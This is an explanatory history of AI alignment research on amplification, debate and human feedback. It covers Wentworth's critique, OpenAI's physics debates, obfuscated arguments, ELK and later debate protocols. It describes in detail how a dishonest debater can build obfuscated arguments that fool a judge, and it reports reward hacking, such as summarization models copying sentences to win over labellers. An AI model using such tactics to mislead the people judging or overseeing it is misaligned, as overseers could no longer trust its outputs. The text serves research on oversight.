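John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, drew a much harsher conclusion in 2022. He attacked the whole idea of splitting up problems, though he admitted his critique was deliberately one-sided. He saw Christiano's ideal, the endless tree of people consulting copies of themselves, as an infinite bureaucracy. Real bureaucracies perform badly, he argued, even though most people in them are trying to help, because it is hard to coordinate people and to divide work into parts that fit together.

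Wentworth thought that businesses had already run the experiment many times. When a business owner needs a contract, the owner knows what the business needs and a lawyer knows the law, but an owner who is also a legal expert will usually get a better contract than the two of them working together. Companies would profit greatly from a general way to close that gap, and they haven't found one. Wentworth saw the relay as confirmation, because a player had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that somebody, usually the same person, would eventually ignore them and solve the whole puzzle in one turn.

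Other researchers replied that a tree of AI copies would differ from a company in important ways. Employees have rival interests, and much of the economic theory explaining why organisations are inefficient depends on that. Wentworth answered that the startups he had worked for, with about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, still had plenty of coordination problems. One of his supporters described a shared house during the pandemic. The housemates trusted each other completely but had no easy way to tell each other how much things mattered, so they spent hours each week negotiating rules until they agreed to charge each other for every unit of infection risk.

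Wentworth also worried about which messages would travel up a very large tree. If someone near the bottom sends up an alarming but false claim, others may pass it on because it seems too urgent to leave out. With enough people, the claims that reach the top could be the ones most likely to be repeated, even if everyone is honest.

Wentworth found another reply more convincing. A company has to teach its procedures to each employee separately, but if all the workers are copies of one model, the designers can work out an elaborate procedure once and every copy will know it. He thought someone should prioritise testing this with people. He was less impressed by the argument from size. If each copy can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification imitate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which is unlike any organisation that has ever existed. He said organisations seem to get worse as they grow,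 so he saw no reason to expect this one to get better.

The relay doesn't settle the argument. One person who disagreed with Wentworth had predicted its difficulties, guessing that a particular puzzle would take more than 50 times as long as it would take one person, and would have been more hopeful about turns of 30 minutes. Wentworth's evidence from companies is indirect but plentiful, and it covers the kind of open-ended work that amplification was supposed to handle. The replies to him depend on advantages of AI copies that no experiment with people had tested. His critique does much more damage to the hope that almost any hard task can be split up than to the idea that some tasks can be. Amplification needs the broader claim to be true if it is to compete with other ways of building AI.

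Ought stopped its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, without trying the deeper argument trees that its own study called for. It then built Elicit, introduced as a tool to help forecasters reason about the future. By 2022, Elicit had become an assistant for reviewing scientific literature, and Ought still described its design as "an implementation of factored cognition." In the forum answers collected as *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, Stuhlmüller called it a bet on dividing tasks into steps that people can understand, rather than training a system only on its final results. Elicit can't replace the experiments with people, because a useful product shows only that some research tasks split up well, and its designers can choose which ones.

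### OpenAI's physics debates

While Ought worked on film reviews, the group at OpenAI tested debate. During the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues had one person defend the correct answer to a question and another defend a clearly worse one. They first planned an ordinary study in which the debaters would take turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time, and many paid online workers would read the transcripts and choose a winner. The researchers would compare the workers' accuracy with that of people who had seen no arguments, or only a single explanation.

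The online workers rushed, so the researchers replaced them with better judges who could talk to the debaters. Debate still didn't work reliably, even when very able and motivated judges spent about an hour on it, so lack of effort didn't explain the failure. Barnes and colleagues dropped the statistical comparison and instead aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They wanted the rules to give honest debaters a built-in advantage, because a more skilful liar might erase a small one.

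Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water, the melted ice weighs as much as the ice did, and the air weighs next to nothing. This puzzle was a good test because debaters can understand it thoroughly and judges still find it confusing. A puzzle about slinky springs was less suitable because neither the debaters nor the researchers could find a convincing explanation for what the spring did in videos.

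The debates failed partly because liars could avoid committing themselves. When an honest debater asked what would happen if the ice had varying density, the liar pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and raised a new question. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and the debaters ended up repeating their most persuasive points. A liar could also win by getting the judge to accept a misleading way of dividing up the problem, because the conclusion could then be wrong even if every later statement was true.

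Barnes and colleagues responded with stricter rules. In each round, each side writes an argument of two to four claims in no more than 250 characters, then objects to the other's argument. A debater can accept an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round, and the last round decides the debate. The researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, so the rules would have to work under bad conditions.

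These rules stopped liars from changing the subject, but the claims now had to be very short, and short claims are often ambiguous.

### The ambiguous iceberg

In one debate about a floating iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water a floating object pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The flaw in this argument is the word "its" in "its displacement".

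To illustrate the trick, suppose the ice weighs 90 grams, so it has to push aside 90 cubic centimetres of water to float. At first, 70 of those might be ice and 20 might be the bubble. Once the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 90 cubic centimetres of it are under water. The ice alone now displaces 90 cubic centimetres instead of 70, but the combined displacement of ice and air is still 90, so the water level hasn't changed.

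The dishonest argument has two steps, each true only under a different meaning of "the iceberg". The first step, that the iceberg's displacement increases, is true only of the ice alone. The second, that the water spills over if displacement increases, follows only for the ice and air together. If the honest debater attacks the first step, the liar says that "the iceberg" meant the ice, and if the honest debater attacks the second, the liar says it meant the ice and air together.

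This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The honest debater could explain the trick to the judge, but the explanation took up space, was hard to follow and didn't work reliably. The judge can't just penalize ambiguity either, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will also be ambiguous. Because displacement is a fairly simple idea, Barnes and colleagues expected the problem to be worse in less familiar subjects. It is also a difficulty for any method that breaks a question into small pieces, since each piece loses the context that made its meaning clear. The judges of the film-review claims had faced much the same problem.

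### Questioning an earlier copy

The group's solution was cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent as they were when they made a particular claim, so the copy doesn't know which step is now being challenged. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time, and the debater can quote useful answers later.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says no, the honest debater quotes that answer to attack the second step. If it says yes, the first step is false. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. A liar who refuses to answer is harder to deal with, but Barnes and colleagues hoped the honest debater could rephrase the question and then quote the evasions. They also reasoned that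 a liar who wouldn't say what a claim meant shouldn't be able to build on it.

Unlike a courtroom witness who has heard the earlier testimony, the copy cannot adjust its story to fit what has been said, so a lying debater has to settle every detail of the argument at the start or risk contradiction.

Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. In the idealised game, debate without it can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. It can't go further because the judge reads only a short transcript, and a computer with about that much memory could work out the winner by trying every possible debate in turn. Cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long. Computer scientists believe NEXP is much larger than PSPACE.

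To see where the gain comes from, suppose a liar gives the wrong result for a calculation with 2ⁿ steps. The honest debater wants to find the error by repeated halving, as with the count of primes, starting with the contents of the computer's memory halfway through. But if the memory is too large to describe in the transcript, the liar can only describe the halfway point vaguely, and can later interpret that description to suit whichever half the honest debater attacks.

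With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the liar from the start of the debate for any single bit of memory at any step of the calculation. The copies can't communicate, so they can avoid contradicting each other only by answering as though the liar had written down the whole calculation in advance. That record would contain a false step. The theorem assumes that the debaters know everything about each other, so the honest debater can predict the answers, go straight to the false step and show the judge the few bits involved. If the liar then gives different values for those bits, an earlier copy's answers reveal the change.

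The researchers could not copy a human debater, so they needed a substitute. In one version, a debater who suspected that the opponent had changed their meaning could go back to the earlier round, get a definite answer and replay the debate from there. This depended on both players' good faith, because a dishonest debater who was losing could otherwise keep going back forever. Another version, which the researchers had not tried, would use teams of two, with one member of each team out of the room. If Alice thought Bob had changed his answer to suit the situation, Bob's partner would read the debate up to the disputed claim and answer the same question. Alice's partner would then see both answers, and Alice's team would win if her partner could tell which one came from Bob's partner. A reader of Barnes and colleagues pointed out that a blind guess would be right half the time, so any team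 that expected to lose should demand the test at once.

Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several real examples, but they gave no success rate for the new rules, so it is unclear how close the rules came to the 90% target. They were also unsure how the rule would work in training. It rewards a debater for being predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy of the same model. They compared this to a team game of rock-paper-scissors in which all players think alike and teammates must make the same move but have no way to agree on it in secret. They suspected the game had no stable solution, in which case training might never settle.

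Another difficulty was that judges were instructed to assume one debater was completely honest, so any clear lie lost the debate. This makes judging easier, and it is harmless if perfect honesty beats every lie. But early in training, a model will be somewhat dishonest whichever side it argues. If the judge rewards only perfect honesty, and not small improvements, the model may have no way to learn it.

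Cross-examination reveals what a dishonest debater meant, and an honest debater who can find the flaw in it should then win. By the end of 2019, however, the physics debates had also produced arguments that the honest debater was fairly sure contained a mistake but could not say where.

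## Why did obfuscated arguments threaten both methods, and have they been answered?

Irving had described the underlying difficulty before it appeared in the physics debates. In an example from the slides for his April 2019 talk, Alice claims that there are no black swans. Bob answers that he can't find one, but that nobody can be confident they don't exist. Alice tells the judge that Bob is really smart and could certainly find one if it existed. In the idealised game Alice should win, because Bob has no counterexample. Irving commented that for some questions this is nonsense.

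Suppose the judge starts out undecided about whether black swans exist. If Bob would find an existing black swan 99% of the time, his failure to find one lowers the probability that they exist to about 1%. If he would find one only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to about 47%. The transcript is the same in both cases. Bob can point out that swans are small and the world is big, and sometimes that will be enough. But in general the strength of the evidence depends on how capable Bob is, which the judge can't work out from the argument. Self-play keeps the debaters equally strong, but both may be bad at finding swans.

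Irving listed several possible remedies, found a weakness in most of them, and left the list open. Researchers could train on questions whose answers they know and hope that the training generalizes to harder ones, which he called "sketchy". They could train a debater to predict, after a short search, what a search twice as long would find, but that would help only slightly. They could compare similar problems, since finding a solution to one but not the other is some evidence that the other has none. Or the debaters could argue about whether a counterexample could be found, which sometimes works but doesn't account for Bob's ability.

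### A flaw that nobody can find

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false answer that contains a flaw neither debater can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being the flawed one. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose.

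Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its publishers made by multiplying two large primes and issued as a challenge. Nobody has recovered the primes, but computers can quickly show that a number this size isn't prime, because some tests detect this without finding any factors. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. The honest debater runs such a test and proves that the test is always right when it reports that a number isn't prime. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X.

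At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. Anyone who could reliably tell could keep narrowing the range and so factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can then make the same complaint about the honest proof, saying that one of its steps is wrong but it's impossible to tell which.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to factor the number. A reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. Barnes and Christiano offered the example as a simplified picture and noted that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

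A second construction, from formal logic, works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a claim A that seems as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these statements is false. If A is false, the second statement is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false. If A is true, the second statement is false, because A is true and F is false.

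The debater can then defend either statement in the same way. To defend a statement P, the debater picks another claim B with even odds and splits P into

$$B \Rightarrow P \qquad \text{and} \qquad (B \Rightarrow P) \Rightarrow P$$

where the arrow means "implies". If P is true, both parts are true. If P is false, exactly one part is false: the first if B is true, and the second if B is false. Splitting both of the original statements therefore gives four, of which one is false, and finding it requires knowing whether A is true and then whether the next claim is.

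Ten rounds of splitting give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, statements, one of which is false. A judge who checks 20 at random will find it about 2% of the time, and needs to check 512 for an even chance. In the debates Irving and colleagues imagined, Bob steered the judge towards the half containing the false statement at every split. Here Bob has to guess, and he will guess right at all ten splits in only one debate out of 1,024.

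Barnes and Christiano also gave a version of the recipe for ordinary language, without nested implications. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater repeats this many times. Some of the subclaims will be false, and enough false assumptions make almost anything easy to defend.

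### Why the judge can't tell the difference

An honest argument can look just like this. Some true answers rest on a long chain of reasoning in which a few errors would ruin the conclusion. The dishonest debater can claim that there must be a mistake somewhere without pointing to one. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater defends and the other rejects. Checking individual steps rarely tells the judge which argument is honest, because almost every step in the dishonest one is correct too.

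By this time the rules allowed debaters to give probabilities, including conditional ones. An honest debater could say that A was 50% likely to be true and that, if it was, the next claim was certainly false. This tells the judge that one of the two is wrong, but not which one. In the example with 1,024 statements, the liar gives each one a probability of 100% and the honest debater gives it 99.9%, so the judge would have to tell those two figures apart. Barnes and Christiano met the same difficulty with honest arguments on their physics questions. In two partly worked-out arguments of about 30 claims each, the largest disagreement about any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of something to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

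The researchers looked for other signs of dishonesty. An obfuscated argument doesn't reflect how the debater reached the conclusion, but an honest expert's argument may not either. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems takes shortcuts that a layperson has no reason to trust, and so has to build a different and much longer argument for the layperson. For the same reason, length and complexity don't distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones.

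One reader suggested a second debate about whether the first argument was obfuscated. An author replied that this was the obvious next step, but that the honest debater's reasons might be hard to defend. They might amount to a feeling, gained from practice, that one way of setting up a problem gets messy and another stays clean.

A judge who trusts any argument in which nobody can find a flaw will reward obfuscation, but a judge who distrusts every long argument that might be obfuscated will reject many honest ones.

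### What remains of the guarantee

The theorems showing that debate can solve problems in PSPACE, and in NEXP with cross-examination, assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had never expected real debaters to have that. They had hoped a trained model could use its concepts to pick out the important parts of an enormous argument, so that nobody would have to go through all of it, but they now called this hope overly optimistic.

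If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions about problems in a much smaller class, MA (Merlin–Arthur). In these problems, Merlin writes down a proof of manageable length and Arthur checks it using some random choices, so MA is close to NP. A reader suggested having each debater write out a full argument in advance, in language the judge understands, and letting the opponent quote any unsupported passage. An author agreed that this works, but only when the argument is short enough to write down, which is the limit that MA describes.

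At that point debate has lost much of its purpose. Barnes and Christiano noted that if developers can check every step, they can have both debaters write out their entire proofs and check them with a model trained to imitate a human checker. Debate could still verify arguments too long for an unaided person, but perhaps only ones small compared with the computation spent on training. The exception is a robust argument, which is wrong only if it contains many flaws, so a random check has a fair chance of finding one.

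In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a judge needs to read very little of a debate, but that doesn't change this, because their proof still assumes all-powerful debaters.

### The same fault in amplification

Amplification can split a question into parts that the model can't answer, even without an opponent to plant a flaw. Suppose a person wants to know whether a huge number has factors, and divides the range of possible factors into 1,024 intervals. For each interval, the model's best guess is that it contains none. If there is one factor in the range, the model is right about 1,023 intervals, but the person still wrongly concludes that the number has no factors.

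Anyone who knows about primality tests would avoid this split, but on an unfamiliar subject, the person may not know which subquestions are beyond the model. Replying to a reader of *Debate update*, one author wrote that an amplification tree that reaches a wrong answer this way can look the same as a good one until somebody unpacks all of it.

### How strong was the evidence?

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. They published three, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early splits in each, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than checking every claim.

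The sample was small, and the people who judged the flaws hard to find were close to the project. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, the answer was "Not systematically". The tactic was also less clearly useful in free-form debates, where liars had plenty of simpler tactics. Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier, and Barnes and Christiano didn't claim to have discovered it. They added evidence that people could often construct such arguments in ordinary language, about ordinary physics. This shows that the idealised theorems don't protect real debates, but not how often a trained model would find the tactic or win with it.

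### Knowledge that doesn't come from arguments

Barnes and Christiano distinguished knowledge gained by reasoning in steps from knowledge gained by generalising from data. Debate is suited to checking the first kind. They suspected that many important decisions rest on the second, and that developers would need some way to trust what a model had learned from examples.

Christiano's proposal for this was learning the prior, also known as imitative generalisation. Ordinarily, a model finds a pattern in labelled examples and applies it to new cases, and nobody knows whether people would endorse the pattern. Christiano wanted training to search instead for written background knowledge, *z*, that people could read and use. For dog photographs, *z* might be a set of notes on how to tell the breeds apart. The best notes score highest on

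$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_i \log P_H(y_i \mid x_i, z)$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the notes before seeing the examples. The second measures how well people with the notes would predict each label *y* from its photograph *x*. A model then learns to imitate the answers people give to new cases using the notes. For a difficult science, however, the notes might be far too long for anyone to read, so people would need amplification or debate to use them, and obfuscated arguments could return.

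In 2020, Christiano and Barnes described the aim of their work as getting models to tell people honestly everything they know. For example, a model that recommends a plan because of its consequences should also report those consequences. Christiano next pursued this aim at the Alignment Research Center as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, which includes knowledge for which the model has no argument that people could follow.

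The centre's main example, from December 2021, is a vault that holds a diamond and has a camera pointed at it. A model predicts what the camera will show, and its internal information may include that a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture in front of the lens. Developers train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases where they know the truth. The model could learn to report its internal information or to report what a person watching the camera would believe, and either would fit those cases equally well. The answers differ only when the person is wrong, and developers have no labels for those cases. Christiano and his colleagues described many training strategies and a way each might fail. ELK is a more ambitious goal than repairing debate, and it remained an open problem.

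### Writing out the whole argument

Other researchers kept debate and tried to change its rules. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, asked for a game that an honest debater could win without doing much more work than it takes to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Their basic protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of her solution. Where a step calls for human judgment, she predicts what a person would say.
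2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question, and Alice wins if it is correct.

For a problem that takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory, the theorem bounds the honest debater's work by a constant times *T* log *T* and the judge's by a constant times *S* log *T*. The number of questions put to people doesn't grow with the size of the problem. For a million steps, log *T* is about 20, so the honest debater does roughly 20 times as much work as solving the problem takes, up to the constant. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to problems where Alice has to devise a plan and then justify it. They also extended it to human judgments that vary, by having Alice predict the probability of each answer and letting the judge test a disputed prediction by asking several times. They checked one of their main theorems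 in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

These rules avoid obfuscation because Alice can't leave any part of her argument for later. Every step is small enough for Bob to check himself, so he can go through them all and find the false one. But Alice has to write the complete argument in steps that people could judge. For a literature review on caffeine and learning, she would have to set out every decision about every study. In effect, the protocol leaves the limit that Barnes and Christiano had described in place and makes debate efficient within it.

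That limit may be severe. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up on the same work, considers a model that has learned fast shortcuts which people can't judge directly. Suppose its argument has 1,000 steps and each would take 1,000 smaller steps to explain, so the full version has a million. If Alice writes the short version and Bob chooses one step to expand, they need only 2,000 steps in all. But if the short version contains steps that neither debater can check, Alice can hide one false answer among them, and Bob again has to guess where it is.

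The article suggests letting Bob expose Alice's bluff. In the factoring example, he could multiply two new primes, so that he knows the factors, and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some interval. If the copy can't answer, Alice presumably couldn't have known the answers she gave in the debate. This works only if Bob can make test questions that look just like the real ones.

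Neither condition always holds. Cryptographic puzzles like those used in Bitcoin mining are easy to check, but nobody knows an easy way to produce a typical one together with its solution. A reader raised a simpler objection, that the fresh copy could say it doesn't know. An author agreed that the idea needs some proof that the two questions are equally difficult, and said they didn't know how to provide one.

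### Putting probabilities on the steps

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (May 2025) outlined how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate was safe. It identified obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to match what people would conclude after examining everything. The hope was that a new protocol, which *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* introduced the next month, would address this problem.

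The new protocol no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, gives an answer, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the claim is true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
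4. The rules compare what these probabilities imply about the main claim with his earlier estimate of it, and Alice scores if she correctly predicted the direction of the difference.
5. Alice picks a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with a human judgment. Alice's score in each round is

$$w \cdot a \cdot (\text{outcome} - \hat{p})$$

where *p̂* is Bob's earlier estimate, and *a* is 1 if Alice called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 otherwise. The outcome is 1 or 0, drawn at random from Bob's new probabilities until the last round. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. If he gave a claim 30% and his probabilities for its parts imply 80%, an Alice who said "too low" gains half of the weight *w* on average. The weight grows from round to round, so an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in a contradiction wins back more than she has lost.

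Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part and says his estimate is too low, then before weighting she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so her average gain is zero. In the original game, Alice won when nobody could find the flaw in her argument. Here she also has to find an error in Bob's estimates, but she knows no more than he does about which part is false.

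The theorem has two halves. The first covers an Alice who knows the answer to every subclaim and whose argument is stable, a condition explained below. Whatever Bob does, her expected score is at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

where *d* is the number of levels of splitting and ρ measures how sensitive her argument is to mistakes. The second half says that for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who holds her average score to that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. An Alice who is right 80% of the time can therefore earn at most about 80% of the honest score. It follows that, if the conditions almost always hold, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly once both sides are playing close to their best, with Bob adapting to her strategy.

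### Which arguments are stable?

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. For example, suppose that 66 of 99 studies support a drug and the claim is that a majority do. To overturn the claim, 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong, which is about a quarter, so ρ is about 4. In a proof with 99 steps that must all be correct, one error is enough to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 99.

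Bob can defeat a fragile argument, even a correct one, by doubting each part a little. The protocol then rejects a true answer but doesn't accept a false one, so it needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as computer-checked proofs and use the new rules for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. No one knows whether most of the questions people care about have stable arguments.

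The guarantee has other gaps. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step needs the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to train him. The bound on his size grows as 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, and with 99 studies the bound is far too large to be useful. The reward for honesty is small even in favourable cases. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096, when the last round alone can be worth up to 1.

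The first version of the theorem was also wrong, because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Three researchers found the mistake and then joined as authors. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments were a problem, and found the paper's title a bit misleading. Barnes had always thought the hard part was accepting honest arguments that look obfuscated. A judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting everything suspicious, and the new protocol does something similar with unstable arguments. Barnes thought the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. A full answer would have to recognise when debaters can quickly see which step is wrong, as mathematicians often can with a proposed lemma, and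 when they are only guessing.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) describes a newer protocol that removes some of the gaps. Alice says which of her subclaims are true, and Bob can win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most. If Alice falsely says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim when only a minority do, at least 17 of the 66 must be lies, so a random choice finds one about a quarter of the time. If the chance of finding a lie is at least 1 in ρ at each level, the chance of catching her over *d* levels is at least 1 in ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would expose her 95% of the time. Checking the whole tree would require examining more than nine billion claims. The guarantee covers every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy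 whatever the other does.

The same work proves that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers, counting Bob's checks as well as the judge's. This nearly confirms Barnes and Christiano's 2020 suspicion that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would probably find its flaws. The work leaves open whether Bob could do better by using his own ability to solve the problem, or whether researchers could drop the assumption about human judgment.

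### An attempt to train it

All these results describe what the best players would do. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models to play prover-estimator debate, which they describe as the first complete test of the protocol. They used small Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and took questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge and voted on the final subclaims.

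The estimator trained after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and the prover trained by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch. If training had worked as the theory suggests, the estimates should have become more accurate and the prover should have learned to make sound arguments.

Neither happened. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. Training hardly changed the prover's behaviour. Larger models did no better, and the 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator rated nearly everything close to 50%, even though it had access to the passage.

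Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. They argue that it is not just a matter of scale, but their evidence for this is thin. A prover that barely changes hasn't explored the game, so its results reveal little about where a capable prover would end up, and all three models were very small by the standards of 2026. Their estimator also learned from the judge's verdicts, whereas Bob's reward in the theorem is the opposite of Alice's score. The study does show that training may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists on paper. That is a fair warning about the theorem, since nobody knows how to build its Bob.

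Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the protocol. They kept the debates short and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test the protocol's resistance to obfuscation. They put that test last in their plan for future work, once there is a version of the game that models can learn to play.

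## What happened when the team applied human feedback to language models?

Amplification and debate both need models that can use language to answer subquestions or respond to an opponent's arguments, which simulated robots and Atari agents can't do. So while Barnes and colleagues had people stand in for the models, other members of the Reflection team were training language models on human preferences.

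Christiano later recalled trying human feedback on an older type of language model in mid-2017, but the approach didn't look promising. He had hoped for a first amplification prototype by about the end of 2018. The first published results came in September 2019 and involved no amplification. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* presented them as groundwork and called language a necessary ingredient for amplification and debate, which "target the reasoning behind preferences."

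### A model that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with much the same method that had taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Paid labellers read four possible continuations of a text and picked the best.

Language required one addition. A model that pursues reward alone can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. In a test that rewarded positive-sounding text, one model wrote "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

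$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score for response *y* to text *x*, ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 would give that response, and π is the probability that the model in training would. If training has made a response 100 times more likely, the logarithm is about 4.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.46 from the response's reward, so its score has to be at least that much higher to justify the change. The penalty keeps the writing natural and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are reliable.

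For simple changes of style, 5,000 comparisons were enough. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when judging for happy text and 86% of the time when judging for vivid description. Using 20,000 comparisons made little difference.

Summarization was harder. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model trained on 60,000 comparisons to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they also preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the human-written summaries, 97% and 89% of the time. The model had learned to do something similar, copying whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles.

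Copying makes summaries more accurate, because a sentence lifted from an article is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each type and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human summaries, only 8 Reddit summaries and 19 news summaries were accurate, often because it swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. The copying model was also somewhat selective. It copied the opening words of 28% of Reddit posts, but almost never when the post began with a greeting such as "hi".

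Still, the researchers disagreed with the labellers, finding the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI had instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, which is very quick to check. It concluded that labellers could save time by choosing whichever summary copied. When choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post, two labellers agreed 46% of the time and two researchers 61%, but a labeller and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. These samples were small, but the pattern is consistent with labellers sharing a habit that the researchers didn't have.

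This was the same kind of failure as the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object, but people are capable of understanding a Reddit post. The labellers had a reason to work fast, and the researchers couldn't check the labels properly because training needed new ones within about 30 minutes. Human judgment can evidently fail as a training signal even on tasks that people are able to judge.

The fast schedule also meant that nobody was watching when a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. The same error reversed the penalty, so the model still wrote fluent English while it was trained to get the lowest possible ratings. The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The labellers rated the text correctly throughout, but the researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues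 suggested letting labellers stop training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line.

### Better labels

For the next study, the team put much more effort into working with its labellers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, it hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than per summary, and answered their questions in a chat room and on video calls. It also collected labels in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check them. Labellers now agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

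Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons and trained larger, GPT-3-style models. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, and about 70% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback.

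Part of that gain came from length, because labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and the models learned to write them as long as the rules allowed. Adjusting for this lowered the larger model's figure from 70% to 65%. The reward model had the same bias, but more strongly. When someone had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

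Labellers gave a perfect score to 45% of the larger model's summaries and 23% of the summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. This doesn't show that the model reached human level, since people don't take great care over summaries of their own Reddit posts.

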